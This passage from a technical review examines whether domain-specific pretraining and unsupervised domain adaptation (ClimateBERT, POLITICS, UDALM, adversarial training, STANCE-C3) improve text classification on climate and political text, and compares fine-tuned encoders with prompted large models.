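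### Why the gains are small

In many of these tasks, a few words strongly indicate the label. In ClimaINS, for example, answers to the survey question about an insurer's plans to reduce its emissions are very likely to contain "emissions". A word-based classifier scored 86.0 on ClimaINS, higher than either encoder, and another did best on TCFD. Calamai and colleagues estimate that such baselines reach about 80% of the score of fine-tuned encoders on topic classification. A general encoder can learn these words from the labelled examples, which leaves little for climate pretraining to add.

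On other tasks, inconsistent labels limit every model, and pretraining on more domain text won't remove that limit. When annotators judged whether a company's climate statement was specific, their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ClimateBERT scored 77 on this task, and a classifier based on word counts scored 75.

Calamai and colleagues suggest building tasks on which a model without domain vocabulary or knowledge would do badly, since those might show a larger benefit from domain-specific pretraining. The closest existing task is checking claims against evidence. One example pairs a claim that melting all of Greenland's ice would raise the oceans by six metres with evidence that gives 7.2 metres. Results on this task are mixed. The two gains above were measured on pairs or groups of evidence under different set-ups. In ClimaBench, which uses one evidence sentence at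 a time and keeps the "not enough information" label, both encoders scored 61.54.

Missing climate vocabulary seems an even less likely explanation for the encoders' errors on the stance tweets. Individual words are not enough to solve that task, since the word-based classifier scored ten points below the encoders, yet climate pretraining added only 0.33 points. Webersinke and colleagues also excluded tweets from the pretraining text, so unfamiliar style is another possible explanation.

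Spokoyny and colleagues also tested whether climate pretraining helps a model work on text from a new source. Cities, states and companies answer different versions of one environmental questionnaire, and the model must match each answer to its question. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct question's position in the model's ordering, with zero for any answer whose correct question falls outside the first ten.

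| Encoder | Trained on → tested on | Score | Trained on the target's answers | Transfer drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateBERT | Cities → states | 0.298 | 0.422 | 0.124 |
| MiniLM | Cities → states | 0.353 | 0.482 | 0.129 |
| ClimateBERT | Cities → companies | 0.465 | 0.753 | 0.288 |
| MiniLM | Cities → companies | 0.489 | 0.755 | 0.266 |

MiniLM is a smaller general encoder already fine-tuned to match web searches with relevant passages, which gave it an advantage on this task. When the labels came from a different source, its performance dropped about as much as ClimateBERT's. The encoder pretrained on political news likewise lost as much as a general encoder in the tests of political leaning.

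### POLITICS: comparing articles on the same story

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, changed the pretraining task as well as the text. They gathered 3.7 million US political news articles from 11 outlets, ranging from Daily Kos on the left to Breitbart on the right, and reduced them to 2.3 million so that left, centre and right counted equally. A program then grouped articles on the same story, using shared words and names and publication dates no more than three days apart, which produced about a million groups averaging 4.3 articles.

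Training continued from RoBERTa with sets of three articles. The first, called the anchor, comes from a left-wing or right-wing outlet. The second covers the same story from the same side, and the third covers it from the opposite side. If a, p and n are the encoder's vectors for these articles, the loss is

loss = max(0, ‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + δ)

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between two vectors and δ is a chosen margin. Suppose the two left-wing articles are 1.0 apart, the right-wing article is 1.2 from the anchor, and δ is 0.5 (all invented figures). The loss is then 0.3. Training pulls the first pair together and pushes the third article away until the gap between the distances reaches 0.5. Because all three articles cover one story, the encoder can't reduce this loss by sorting articles by subject.

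But the model could learn to recognise each outlet's standard phrases, so Liu and colleagues added a second loss of the same form, in which n is an article from the anchor's own outlet about a different story. They combined both losses with a version of MLM that hides names and emotional words more often than other words.

On 11 tasks of predicting political leaning or stance, using labels from each target dataset, POLITICS averaged a macro-F1 of 67.66 and RoBERTa 64.09. A copy of RoBERTa that received only ordinary MLM training on the same news as POLITICS averaged 63.95, so the 2.3 million extra political articles did not raise the average by themselves. This is probably because RoBERTa's original pretraining already included news. The MLM-only copy was the best at predicting hidden words in unseen political news, which again shows that a lower MLM loss need not produce a better classifier.

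Comparing articles accounts for most of the gain. When Liu and colleagues removed the loss that separates left from right, the average fell by 5.8 points, which put it below RoBERTa's. That loss depends on knowing each outlet's political leaning, so POLITICS learned from a form of label during pretraining, and its success is weak evidence of what unlabelled domain text can do.

### Political DEBATE, RooseBERT and PoliBERTweet

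Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) used only labeled data to train Political DEBATE. They trained it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a document makes a given statement true. A user can write any statement, such as "The author of this text supports nuclear energy", and the model judges whether it holds, so one model can handle many tasks without new labels. They started from two sizes of DeBERTa that other researchers had already trained on general inference, and trained them further on political documents from 22 datasets, including tweets, news articles and legislation. The full dataset has 201,691 documents, of which they kept about 15,000 for testing.

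In tests by Burnham and colleagues, Political DEBATE beat the general inference models overall. The gap was widest on tweets that quote another tweet, which often contain two people's opinions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the large version scored 0.88 on these tweets, while the large general model scored below zero and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger generative model, scored 0.29. The model had not seen the test statements, but it had trained on documents of this kind. The researchers had also discarded every document whose original label differed from the one GPT-4 or GPT-4o assigned, which probably removed many of the hard cases. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar political text.

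Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, fine-tuned Political DEBATE for a competition task outside its training data: classifying answers in US presidential interviews as clear replies, ambivalent replies or refusals to reply. Political DEBATE had a macro-F1 of 0.57, about level with BERT at 0.56. A general DeBERTa inference model scored 0.66, but it was the large version and Political DEBATE was the smaller one. An ordinary DeBERTa of the same size as Political DEBATE still scored higher, at 0.64.

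Only 23 of the 308 answers in the test set are refusals, but they determine a third of the score, so chance could explain part of the gap. The training labels may also contribute, because Political DEBATE learned to recognise topics, stances, events and hate speech, but not whether a politician has dodged a question.

In an even harder test, *Who Argues What?* (La Cava, Monea and Greco, 2026) compared RooseBERT (2025), a BERT-type encoder built for political text, with generative models of 7 to 8 billion weights. All the models were fine-tuned on transcripts of 44 US election debates to mark claims, the premises supporting them, and names of people, parties and places.

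| Task | RooseBERT | Best generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Marking claims and premises | 0.530 | 0.745 |
| Marking names and other entities | 0.610 | 0.918 |
| Both together | 0.344 | 0.644 |

Much of the difference on claims comes from identifying where they start. On the first word of a claim, RooseBERT scored 0.113 and the best generative model scored 0.540. On the words inside a claim, the scores were 0.534 and 0.607. The evaluation may have penalised the encoder, because the text rebuilt from its output matched the original transcript in only 59% of debate turns, and a shifted word counts as an error. La Cava and colleagues didn't test a general encoder such as BERT, so the results don't show whether political pretraining helped RooseBERT.

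PoliBERTweet covers tweets, a style of text that ClimateBERT and POLITICS left out. Kawintiranon and Singh (2022), in *PoliBERTweet*, started from BERTweet, a RoBERTa-type encoder pretrained on tweets, and continued its MLM training on political tweets. This collection contains more than 83 million English tweets about the 2020 US election, according to Hugging Face's *Pre-trained BERT on Twitter US Political Election 2020*.

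### Does the style or the topic have to match?

Texts on the same topic can differ greatly in register, the kind of language they use, such as formal or casual, written or spoken. The POLITICS results allow a rough test of how much this matters, because all 11 tasks are political but their registers vary. The table shows the average score for the tasks in each register.

| Register | Tasks | RoBERTa | Ordinary MLM on political news | POLITICS |
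|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 67.6 |
| Speeches in Congress | 1 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Online comments | 3 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| Tweets | 3 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 59.9 |

POLITICS gained about 6.5 points on news, the kind of text it was pretrained on, and lost 0.8 on tweets. Ordinary MLM training on news lowered scores on tweets by 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues also found larger gains on formal and long texts than on informal and short ones.

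The rise on online comments comes almost entirely from one task, predicting a YouTube user's leaning from all of that user's comments, where the score rose from 68.0 to 78.7. The gain on single comments was about one point. News scores rose by 0.2 points on one dataset with 7,878 training articles and by about 10 points on two datasets with fewer than 500. Some of the apparent effect of register could therefore come from the number of labels.

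ClimateBERT's results show the same pattern, but more weakly. It gained 0.5 to 1.8 points on detecting climate paragraphs, risks and net-zero targets, but its average change on the two sets of tweets was slightly negative. The winning English system on the competition's environmental posts also used an encoder trained on tweets, though its sentiment training may explain part of its success.

HateBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on abusive Reddit comments, may have learned the wrong register for political debates. Goyal, Chandra and Singh (2025), in *Analysing Personal Attacks in U.S. Presidential Debates*, applied it to 2,239 lines from the 2016, 2020 and 2024 debates without fine-tuning it on them. It found 94.29% of the personal attacks, but only 15.90% of the lines it flagged were attacks. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which the abuse is blunt and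 informal, unlike the veiled insults of a debate.

The published percentages imply that HateBERT flagged 2,076 of the 2,239 lines as attacks. Its F1 was 27.2, and flagging every line would have given 27.0, because attacks make up 15.6% of the lines. An encoder that misread formal insults would more likely miss them than flag almost everything. The classifier on top of the encoder seems to have learned almost nothing useful for this task, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of register.

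Labelled examples from the right register did help. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary BERT on the debate lines and report an F1 of 89.24, but this figure averages over both classes and mostly reflects the non-attacks, which are easy to classify. Their counts of correct and missed attacks give an F1 of about 68 for attacks alone. When they trained on the debates of 2016 and 2020 and tested on one from 2024, the same calculation gives 69. A general encoder therefore did as well on a new election, as long as the text was still a presidential debate.

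However, matching the register alone is not always enough. In the Arabic experiments described earlier, further pretraining on book reviews did not help encoders judge hotel reviews. To separate the effects of register and topic, researchers could further pretrain three copies of one encoder, one on climate news, one on tweets about any subject, and one on climate tweets, then compare them on the same labelled climate tweets.

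## When no labelled examples come from the target domain

Most tests of continued pretraining described so far used labelled examples from the target domain. But a developer who wants to classify posts about nuclear energy may have labelled examples only from restaurant reviews, along with a large collection of unlabelled posts. Researchers call this setting unsupervised domain adaptation.

The unlabelled posts are useful to the extent that they close the transfer drop, the gap between training on source labels and training on target labels:

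share recovered = (score with source labels and unlabelled target text − score with source labels alone) / transfer drop

One measure of how much unlabelled target-domain text helps is the share of the accuracy drop it recovers. A share of 0% means the text had no effect, and 100% means it helped as much as target labels. Few studies calculate this share, but some publish the three scores it requires, which are accuracy without the unlabelled text, with it, and with target labels. In those studies, unlabelled text usually recovered 20% to 40% of the drop.

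### MLM on target text before fine-tuning on source labels

The simplest method comes from Han and Eisenstein (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextualized Embeddings for Sequence Labeling*, who called the result AdaptaBERT. They trained BERT in two steps, each with its own loss:

1. L_MLM(target text + source text)
2. L_class(source labels)

L_class is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. In step 1 they used all their unlabelled target text and an equal amount of source text. They hid 15% of the tokens, made ten versions of each text with different tokens hidden, and trained on all the versions three times. Alternating the two steps did not improve the results significantly.

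The main task was to tag each word's part of speech in English from the 15th to 17th centuries, using labels from 20th-century text. The old texts contain spellings such as "vnto" and "hym", and a BERT-based tagger got "thee" wrong in 216 of 272 cases. The second task was to find names in tweets, using labels from news articles.

| Target text | Unlabelled target text used | Source labels only | Adapted | Target labels | Share recovered |
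|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old English texts, accuracy | Training texts | 85.3 | 89.8 | 98.8 | 33% |
| Tweets, F1 | Training tweets | 57.7 | 58.9 | 64.3 | 18% |
| Tweets, F1 | Training tweets and a million others | 57.7 | 60.0 | 64.3 | 35% |
| Tweets, F1 | Training and test tweets | 57.7 | 62.8 | 64.3 | 77% |

The gain on the old texts came almost entirely from words missing from the modern training set, where accuracy rose from 71.1 to 86.8. On words in that set, it rose only from 90.4 to 90.8. This fits how MLM works. Because "hath" appears where modern text has "has", the encoder learns to give the two words similar vectors, and the tagger can then treat them alike.

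The 77% in the last row is a special case because the model was pretrained on the test tweets. These came from a narrow period and concerned shootings and cybersecurity, so they contained names that a random sample of tweets might lack. Pretraining on the test texts makes sense for a researcher with a fixed collection to label, but the score is weak evidence of accuracy on later tweets.

These shares come from comparing the adapted model with a BERT that had target labels but no extra pretraining. MLM on target text might also have raised the score of the model with target labels, as further pretraining on political news did for POLITICS, and that could leave the transfer drop as large as before. The drop must have shrunk on the old texts, because even a perfect score with target labels would put the adapted model only 10.2 points behind, compared with 13.5 before. On the tweets, the drop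 would be unchanged if MLM on the million extra tweets had also added 2.3 points to the model with target labels.

### Keeping MLM during fine-tuning

Once fine-tuning on source labels begins, nothing in AdaptaBERT's loss keeps the encoder suited to the target text. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, addressed this by continuing MLM alongside classification. They first trained BERT further on target text, as Han and Eisenstein had done, and then fine-tuned it with a mixed loss:

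L = λ · L_class(source) + (1 − λ) · L_MLM(target)

Each update used 4 labelled source reviews and 32 unlabelled target reviews. The weight on the classification loss, λ, was the source share of the batch, 4/36, or about 0.11. Most of the training signal therefore came from predicting hidden words in the target domain.

The mixed loss also helps developers decide when to stop fine-tuning. They normally stop when the score on held-out labelled examples stops improving, but here they have no such examples from the target domain. Stopping at the lowest classification loss on source reviews gave an average accuracy of 91.30. Stopping at the lowest mixed loss gave 91.74, about the same as training for a fixed ten passes.

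### Penalising features that reveal the domain

Adversarial training aims for an encoder whose vectors do not show which domain a text came from. The developer adds a second classifier that tries to tell source texts from target texts, and trains the encoder to defeat it:

L = L_class(source) − λ_d · L_domain(source, target)

L_domain is the domain classifier's loss, and λ_d sets how much it counts. Each update changes the domain classifier's weights to lower L_domain. The encoder gets the same gradient with its sign reversed, so its weights change to raise L_domain while still lowering the loss on the source labels. If "soup" and "waiter" identify a text as a restaurant review, the encoder learns to reduce whatever in its vectors marks them as restaurant words. The method follows from the Ben-David bound, in which a smaller distance between the domains lowers the upper limit on target error.

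Suppose the domain classifier gives a restaurant review a probability of 0.9 of being a restaurant review. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If the encoder removes all domain information, the probability falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. But the encoder can raise the loss further, to 2.30, by pushing the probability down to 0.1, which makes the classifier confidently wrong. The vectors then separate the domains as clearly as before, with the domain labels swapped. Karouzos and colleagues observed this in their experiments, and only extensive tuning reduced it.

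### Results on Amazon reviews

The standard test is a 2007 collection of Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative. Karouzos and colleagues used reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 2,000 labelled reviews per product type and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. They trained on one type and tested on another, which gives 12 training-test pairs.

In *UDApter*, Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) used reviews of five product types (clothing, baby products, books, cameras and films), which give 20 source-target pairs, with 1,440 labelled training reviews per type. They froze BERT and trained only adapters, small extra layers inside it. Their main method penalises the distance between the vectors of source and target reviews, without a domain classifier. Unlike Karouzos and colleagues, they also report results for a BERT fine-tuned on the target's own labels.

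| Training | Karouzos and colleagues, accuracy | Malik and colleagues, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 89.93 | 83.72 |
| MLM on target text, then source labels | 90.78 | – |
| MLM and source labels together (UDALM) | 91.74 | – |
| Distance penalty, with adapters | – | 85.16 |
| Adversarial training | 87.68 | 49.28 |
| Target labels | – | 87.40 |

UDALM beat training on source labels alone in all 12 domain pairs, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and removed about 18% of the errors. How much of the transfer drop it recovered is unknown, because Karouzos and colleagues give no score for a model trained on target labels. Papers often omit this score, but without it readers can't separate the effect of the domain shift from the difficulty of the target domain. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, a 2023 study of more than 14,000 shifts, found that a harder target domain often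 explains a large fall in score.

In Malik and colleagues' results, the transfer drop averaged 3.68 points, and the distance penalty recovered 1.44 of them, or 39%. More than half of that gain came from the four pairs whose labelled examples were camera reviews, where the penalty recovered 68% of the drop. It recovered 23% in the other 16 pairs and slightly lowered the score in six of those. The largest drop was 12.6 points, from cameras to films, and the penalty recovered 4.0 of them.

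These shares are approximate because training on source labels updated only the adapters, while training on target labels updated all of BERT's weights. Part of the 3.68 points may therefore reflect the training method. With so few target labels, the adapted model beat the target-trained one on three pairs.

Later methods have improved accuracy slightly further. *A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised Distillation For Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023) combines MLM with training the model on its own predictions for unlabelled target text. On five domain pairs with book or DVD reviews as the source, this raised BERT's average accuracy from 90.9% to 92.4%.

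The amount of target text needed is less clear. Karouzos and colleagues limited the target text to between 500 and 14,000 reviews and found that UDALM still improved accuracy with small amounts. For generative models, *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?* (2024) reports that performance fell rapidly as the model saw less of the target domain.

### Does adversarial training help a pretrained encoder?

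In both Amazon studies, adversarial training did worse than using no target text at all. Karouzos and colleagues applied it to a BERT that had already been trained further on target reviews. Their best result across several values of λ_d was still 3.1 points below the same encoder fine-tuned normally. Malik and colleagues' adversarial model failed completely on most pairs, which they attribute to instability with few training examples. They deliberately avoided extensive tuning, so their score of 49.28 is better evidence of the method's fragility than of how well it can work.

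In *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wright and Augenstein (2020) found that adversarial training made DistilBERT's vectors less specific to a domain but had little effect on accuracy. When they trained on reviews of three types of Amazon product and tested on the fourth, accuracy was 89.5% without adversarial training and 89.3% or 89.6% with it, depending on the layer where they applied it. On detecting rumours in tweets about news events, the F1 scores were 62.3 without it and 61.4 or 61.7 with it. Averaging the predictions of one shared model and a separate model for each source domain helped more, raising the rumour F1 score to 64.1.

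Closeness between domains may matter less than the theory suggests. Karouzos and colleagues measured the A-distance, which reflects how easily a classifier can tell two domains apart. Adversarial training and MLM on target text reduced it by similar amounts, but adversarial training lowered accuracy while MLM raised it. UDALM had the lowest error, although it barely reduced the distance.

Older networks gained more from adversarial training. In *Unseen Target Stance Detection with Adversarial Domain Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) treated each stance target as a domain. They trained an LSTM on tweets about atheism, climate change, feminism and abortion, and tested it on tweets about Donald Trump. Adversarial training raised the F1 from 0.484 to 0.519. Because the training data included no text about Trump, the encoder could only learn to ignore what distinguished the four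 known targets. Pretrained encoders may gain less because training on billions of words already gives them much of this generality.

There is also evidence that adversarial methods can help BERT:

- Ryu and Lee (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combined adversarial training with distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. They report improved results on 30 pairs of sentiment domains.
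- *Syntax-Guided Domain Adaptation for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2022) reports a gain of only 1.08 points on aspect-based sentiment. On finding the words that name an aspect, however, the average rose from 37.48 to 44.08, almost all of it from two of four domain pairs.
- In Malik and colleagues' tests on natural language inference, with 69,600 training examples per domain, adversarial training did not collapse. From fiction to telephone conversations it scored 73.72, against 70.83 for adapters trained on source labels alone and 78.41 for target labels.

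The method therefore seems to need many labelled source examples, careful tuning or an added safeguard. *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Long, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes one such safeguard. The researchers alter each text's word vectors slightly in the direction that most confuses the domain classifier, then train BERT to give the original and altered versions similar vectors. This brings the two domains' vectors closer together without forcing a book review to match an unrelated music review. They report better results than ordinary adversarial training, but warn that matching two domains cannot guarantee accuracy on the target without target labels.

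### Stance detection across 16 datasets

Stance datasets, unlike product reviews, do not share one labelling scheme. In *Cross-Domain Label-Adaptive Stance Detection*, Hardalov, Arora and colleagues (2021) collected 16 stance datasets with more than 50 different labels, including "pro", "endorse", "refute", "query" and "comment". A classifier with one output for each label in one dataset cannot predict labels that appear only in another.

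They trained one RoBERTa on all the datasets, with an extra layer for each of four groups (debates, news, social media and a mixed group) and one shared layer, and averaged the outputs. Every label has its own vector, and the model computes

p = softmax(L · h)

where h is the vector for the text and L is the matrix of label vectors. During training, the model chooses only among the labels of the dataset that the text came from. Labels with similar uses, such as "agree" and "support", can end up with similar vectors. Hardalov and colleagues also added an adversarial loss with a weight of 0.01.

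When the model had training labels from every dataset, its average F1 was 65.55. Removing the adversarial loss gave 65.40, so it contributed almost nothing. They then held out each dataset in turn, trained on the other 15 and converted the model's answers into the held-out dataset's labels. They tried three conversions:

| Conversion | Average F1 on the held-out dataset |
|---|---|
| Train on a few broad groups, such as "positive" and "negative" | 32.78 |
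| Choose the label whose name has the most similar word vector | 42.67 (best of five sets of vectors) |
| Group labels by hand and rank the closest alternatives | 49.20 |
| Random guessing | 35.19 |

The best conversion leaves an average transfer drop of about 16 points. The drop averages 29 points on the five datasets of tweets and 10.5 on the other 11. On tweets about company mergers, the score fell from 68.37 to 22.75, barely above the 20.01 of random guessing. On the SemEval-2016 tweets, whose targets include climate change and atheism, it fell from 70.05 to 36.31. The drop was only 1.7 points on the Emergent news dataset, but that test was much easier because one of the 15 training datasets was derived from Emergent.

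Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. "Comment" means roughly "discusses the claim" in the merger tweets, but Hardalov and colleagues had to put the "comment" label of a rumour dataset in the group for "other". Short labels such as "pro" and "con" had word vectors far from those of every other label. The experiment does not separate errors in converting labels from errors in reading the text. Hardalov and colleagues also did not test the held-out datasets without the adversarial loss, so its effect there is unknown.

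Later work changed how labels are handled more than it improved transfer. Political DEBATE (2024) needs no label conversion because it classifies a text by whether it supports a written statement, but it barely beat BERT on politicians' evasive answers. Volf and Simko's 2025 classifiers of political leaning also lost much of their accuracy on new sources, even though their datasets already shared labels.

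### Generated examples for a new stance target

Another approach is to create labelled examples in the target domain by rewriting source texts. In STANCE-C3, Kim, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stance Detection*, did this for tweets about COVID-19 in three steps:

1. A program scores every phrase of one to three words by how strongly it belongs to the source domain rather than the target domain, and hides the highest-scoring phrases.
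2. T5, a generative model, fills the gaps with text that suits the target domain. A tweet about vaccination might become one about face masks.
3. The new text keeps the label of the original, and BERT trains on both.

For tests on a new stance target, they also added a contrastive loss, which gives texts with the same stance similar vectors and pushes apart texts with different stances:

L = λ · L_contrast + (1 − λ) · L_class

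The best value of λ was 0.5. STANCE-C3 was also trained on 30% of the target-domain data with its labels, so it does not suit developers who have no target labels.

Kim and colleagues trained models on vaccination tweets from either before or after the US approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021. They tested them on vaccination tweets from the other period, and on tweets about face masks, Anthony Fauci, school closures and stay-at-home orders.

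| Trained on → tested on | BERT | Best other model | STANCE-C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval → after approval | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.765 |
| After approval → before approval | 0.698 | 0.713 | 0.723 |
| Before approval → four new targets | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
| After approval → four new targets | 0.579 | 0.735 | 0.756 |

The scores are accuracy. BERT trained on tweets from after the approval scored 0.826 on that period, so the transfer drop in the first row is 11.3 points, of which STANCE-C3 recovered 46%. But in the tests across periods, plain BERT may not have had the 30% of target data that STANCE-C3 and the other adapted models had, in which case part of the gain comes from target labels. Compared with those other adapted models, which is fairer, STANCE-C3 leads by only 1 to 2 points.

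On the four new targets, STANCE-C3's lead nearly disappears when measured by the area under the ROC curve. This measure depends less on label balance than accuracy, which can look high when one label is much more common. STANCE-C3 averaged 0.753, against 0.751 for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a generative model that newer ones have long surpassed. For the models trained on later tweets, STANCE-C3 scored 0.745 and Hardalov and colleagues' model scored 0.740.

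Keeping the original label works only if people who support one target tend to support the other. Kim and colleagues saw such a link between vaccination and the other health measures, and left targets with opposing stances to future work. Climate text contains many such targets. If the program turned a post in favour of wind power into one about coal by changing only the topic words, the new post would still be labelled "favour", though the original author probably opposes coal.

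### What unlabelled text cannot reveal

Unlabelled posts show which words people use, which words appear together and how formal the writing is, but not which label an annotator would give. Suppose two teams label the same 1,000 posts as positive or negative, one judging the tone and the other judging whether the writer supports the subject of the post. A model trained on labelled reviews and the unlabelled posts will make the same predictions whichever team's labels are used to test it, because it was trained on neither set. If the teams disagree on 300 posts and the model agrees with the first team on every post, it will score 70% against the second team's labels.

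Han and Eisenstein found a case of this in their old texts. Modern annotators had given "to" its own tag, whether it came before a verb ("going to study") or a place ("going to Italy"), but annotators of the old texts tagged it as a preposition when it came before a place. MLM can teach an encoder that the two uses differ, but the classifier learns from the source labels to give them the same tag. "To" caused 5,337 errors, and similar differences in the tagging rules for "all" and "that" caused another 3,846. Together these three words account for about 18% of AdaptaBERT's errors.

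The three losses described above share this limit because each uses labels only from the source domain. Adversarial training can make the problem worse by moving angry posts that support a target closer to angry reviews. Self-training, in which a classifier labels target-domain texts and then learns from its most confident answers, would make the classifier more confident in the same mistake. Guo and Yu also warn that large pretrained models easily overfit such noisy labels.

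A labelled sample too small for training can still reveal a loss of accuracy. Accuracy measured on 100 posts from the target domain is typically within about 5 points of the true figure, which is precise enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%.

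## Larger general models as an alternative

A developer can explain to a large generative model, in ordinary language, what the labels mean, which an encoder cannot learn from unlabelled posts. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama generate text, so they can answer a question like "Does this author support nuclear energy?" without fine-tuning. They were also trained on far more text than BERT, which should reduce pretraining mismatch. A developer can prompt such a model, fine-tune it on labelled examples, or use it to label or write training examples for a small encoder.

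### Prompting a large model

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four standard datasets and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts for the two large models contained either no labelled examples or a few. Claude's best score was higher than GPT-4o's on every dataset.

| Dataset | Labels for fine-tuning | Best encoder (F1) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (F1) | Encoder cost per million texts | Prompting cost per million texts |
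|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| Short passages from film reviews (SST-2) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The encoders did well partly because they had at least ten times as many labels as there were in the English environmental stance data. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy gaps may have closed.

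Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran a similar comparison on 29 climate datasets, with at most 10,000 training texts each. Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa averaged 74.7, GPT-4o-mini without examples 69.8, and a classifier that only weighs word frequencies 69.2. The researchers read 503 of GPT-4o-mini's errors and judged 44.6% to be clear mistakes by the model, 38.8% ambiguous texts and 16.6% mislabelled texts. They suggest that fine-tuned models may score higher partly because they learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. Learning those habits is useful to a developer who has to reproduce an existing labelling scheme, but it doesn't mean the encoder is better at interpreting climate text.

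The gap was about the same in German. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) tests both approaches on deciding whether a sentence in a climate news article presents a threat or a solution. A fine-tuned German BERT scored 0.83, and Llama 4 Maverick, with a few examples in the prompt, scored 0.78. They disagreed on about 20% of sentences, and in those cases BERT was right about twice as often as Llama. BERT read only the sentence and the one before it. Llama read the whole article, and solutions mentioned elsewhere in it led to false positives.

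### Domain gaps in large models

Large models also do better on some kinds of text than others. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 96.1 on full film reviews but 87.0 on short passages from film reviews. BERT, fine-tuned on each dataset, scored 93.4 and 94.4, respectively. Both datasets are about films, so GPT-4o's lower score on the passages must come from the length of the texts or how people labelled them.

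Results on one climate dataset also depend heavily on the prompt. In *ClimateBERT-NetZero*, Schimanski, Bingler and colleagues (2023) labelled about 3,500 texts as a net-zero target, another emissions target or neither. A fine-tuned ClimateBERT classified 96.6% correctly, compared with 93.8% for a prompted GPT-3.5-turbo.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, but researchers have tested newer models on the same data. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B without examples and 0.89 with five. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 without examples and 0.43 with five. *Climate-ModernBERT* (Yu, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for fine-tuned encoders of 0.987 for ModernBERT without climate pretraining and 0.991 for ClimateBERT. Llama 3.3 is much stronger than GPT-3.5, so its lower scores are probably due more to the prompt and the choice of metric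 than to a lack of climate knowledge.

On the ClimateStance tweets, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.26 without examples, below the 0.30 from always choosing the most common label. With five examples it scored 0.64, above the 0.60 of a full-size RoBERTa fine-tuned on the dataset's training tweets. Llama's lead over RoBERTa is uncertain because the two scores come from separate studies and the test set is small, but its improvement with examples is large. Five tweets can show the model how this dataset uses the label "ambiguous", though they are too few to teach it much about climate arguments.

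The same problem arises with numerical labels. Alshawi, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *The Classics at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, averaged three fine-tuned encoders and got an error (RMSE) of 1.23 on English restaurant reviews and 1.33 on laptops. Kimi-K2 Thinking, a large model used as a baseline by the competition's organisers, had errors of 2.14 and 2.18, slightly worse than always guessing the average rating. A model of that size can tell praise from complaint, so the errors probably arose because its ratings didn't match how the annotators used the 1–9 scales.

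### Fine-tuning a large model

In the study of US election debates described earlier, La Cava and colleagues also tested the generative models with prompts alone. With a few examples in the prompt, the best model scored 0.532 on marking claims and premises, 0.673 on names and other entities, and 0.317 on both together. These scores are close to those of the fine-tuned RooseBERT but far below those of the fine-tuned generative models, which reached 0.644 on both together. The generative models' lead over RooseBERT therefore came from combining a large model with fine-tuning on labelled examples. Counting only turns with unchanged text still left a gap of 0.26 on the combined task.

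The training and test turns in this experiment came from the same debates. When La Cava and colleagues held out nine whole debates, the fine-tuned model's scores fell by only 2.4% to 5.0%. In the stance competition's data, the fine-tuned Llama also performed about as well on the English posts, where the source changed, as on the Chinese and German texts.

Large models do not win on every task, however. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, compared ModernBERT-large with Llama 3.1 8B on decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. They also continued the pretraining of both models on 300,511 Czech court decisions. Legal experts had labelled 272 decisions, with 9,183 paragraphs, for three tasks:

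- Finding the paragraphs that contain a legal argument.
- Sorting the arguments into eight types, such as appeals to earlier cases or to a law's purpose.
- Deciding whether the whole decision is formalistic, meaning that it follows the wording of the rules over their purpose. A formalistic judge would reject an appeal filed one day late even if the lawyer had been in hospital.

The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for cases where the label applies and one for cases where it does not. Always choosing the most common answer scores 46.6, 49.4 and 37.0 on the three tasks.

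| Task | ModernBERT | ModernBERT with court decisions | Llama | Llama with court decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments | 82.5 | 82.6 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Argument type | 67.3 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| Formalistic or not | 73.8 | 82.2 | 75.9 | 78.0 |

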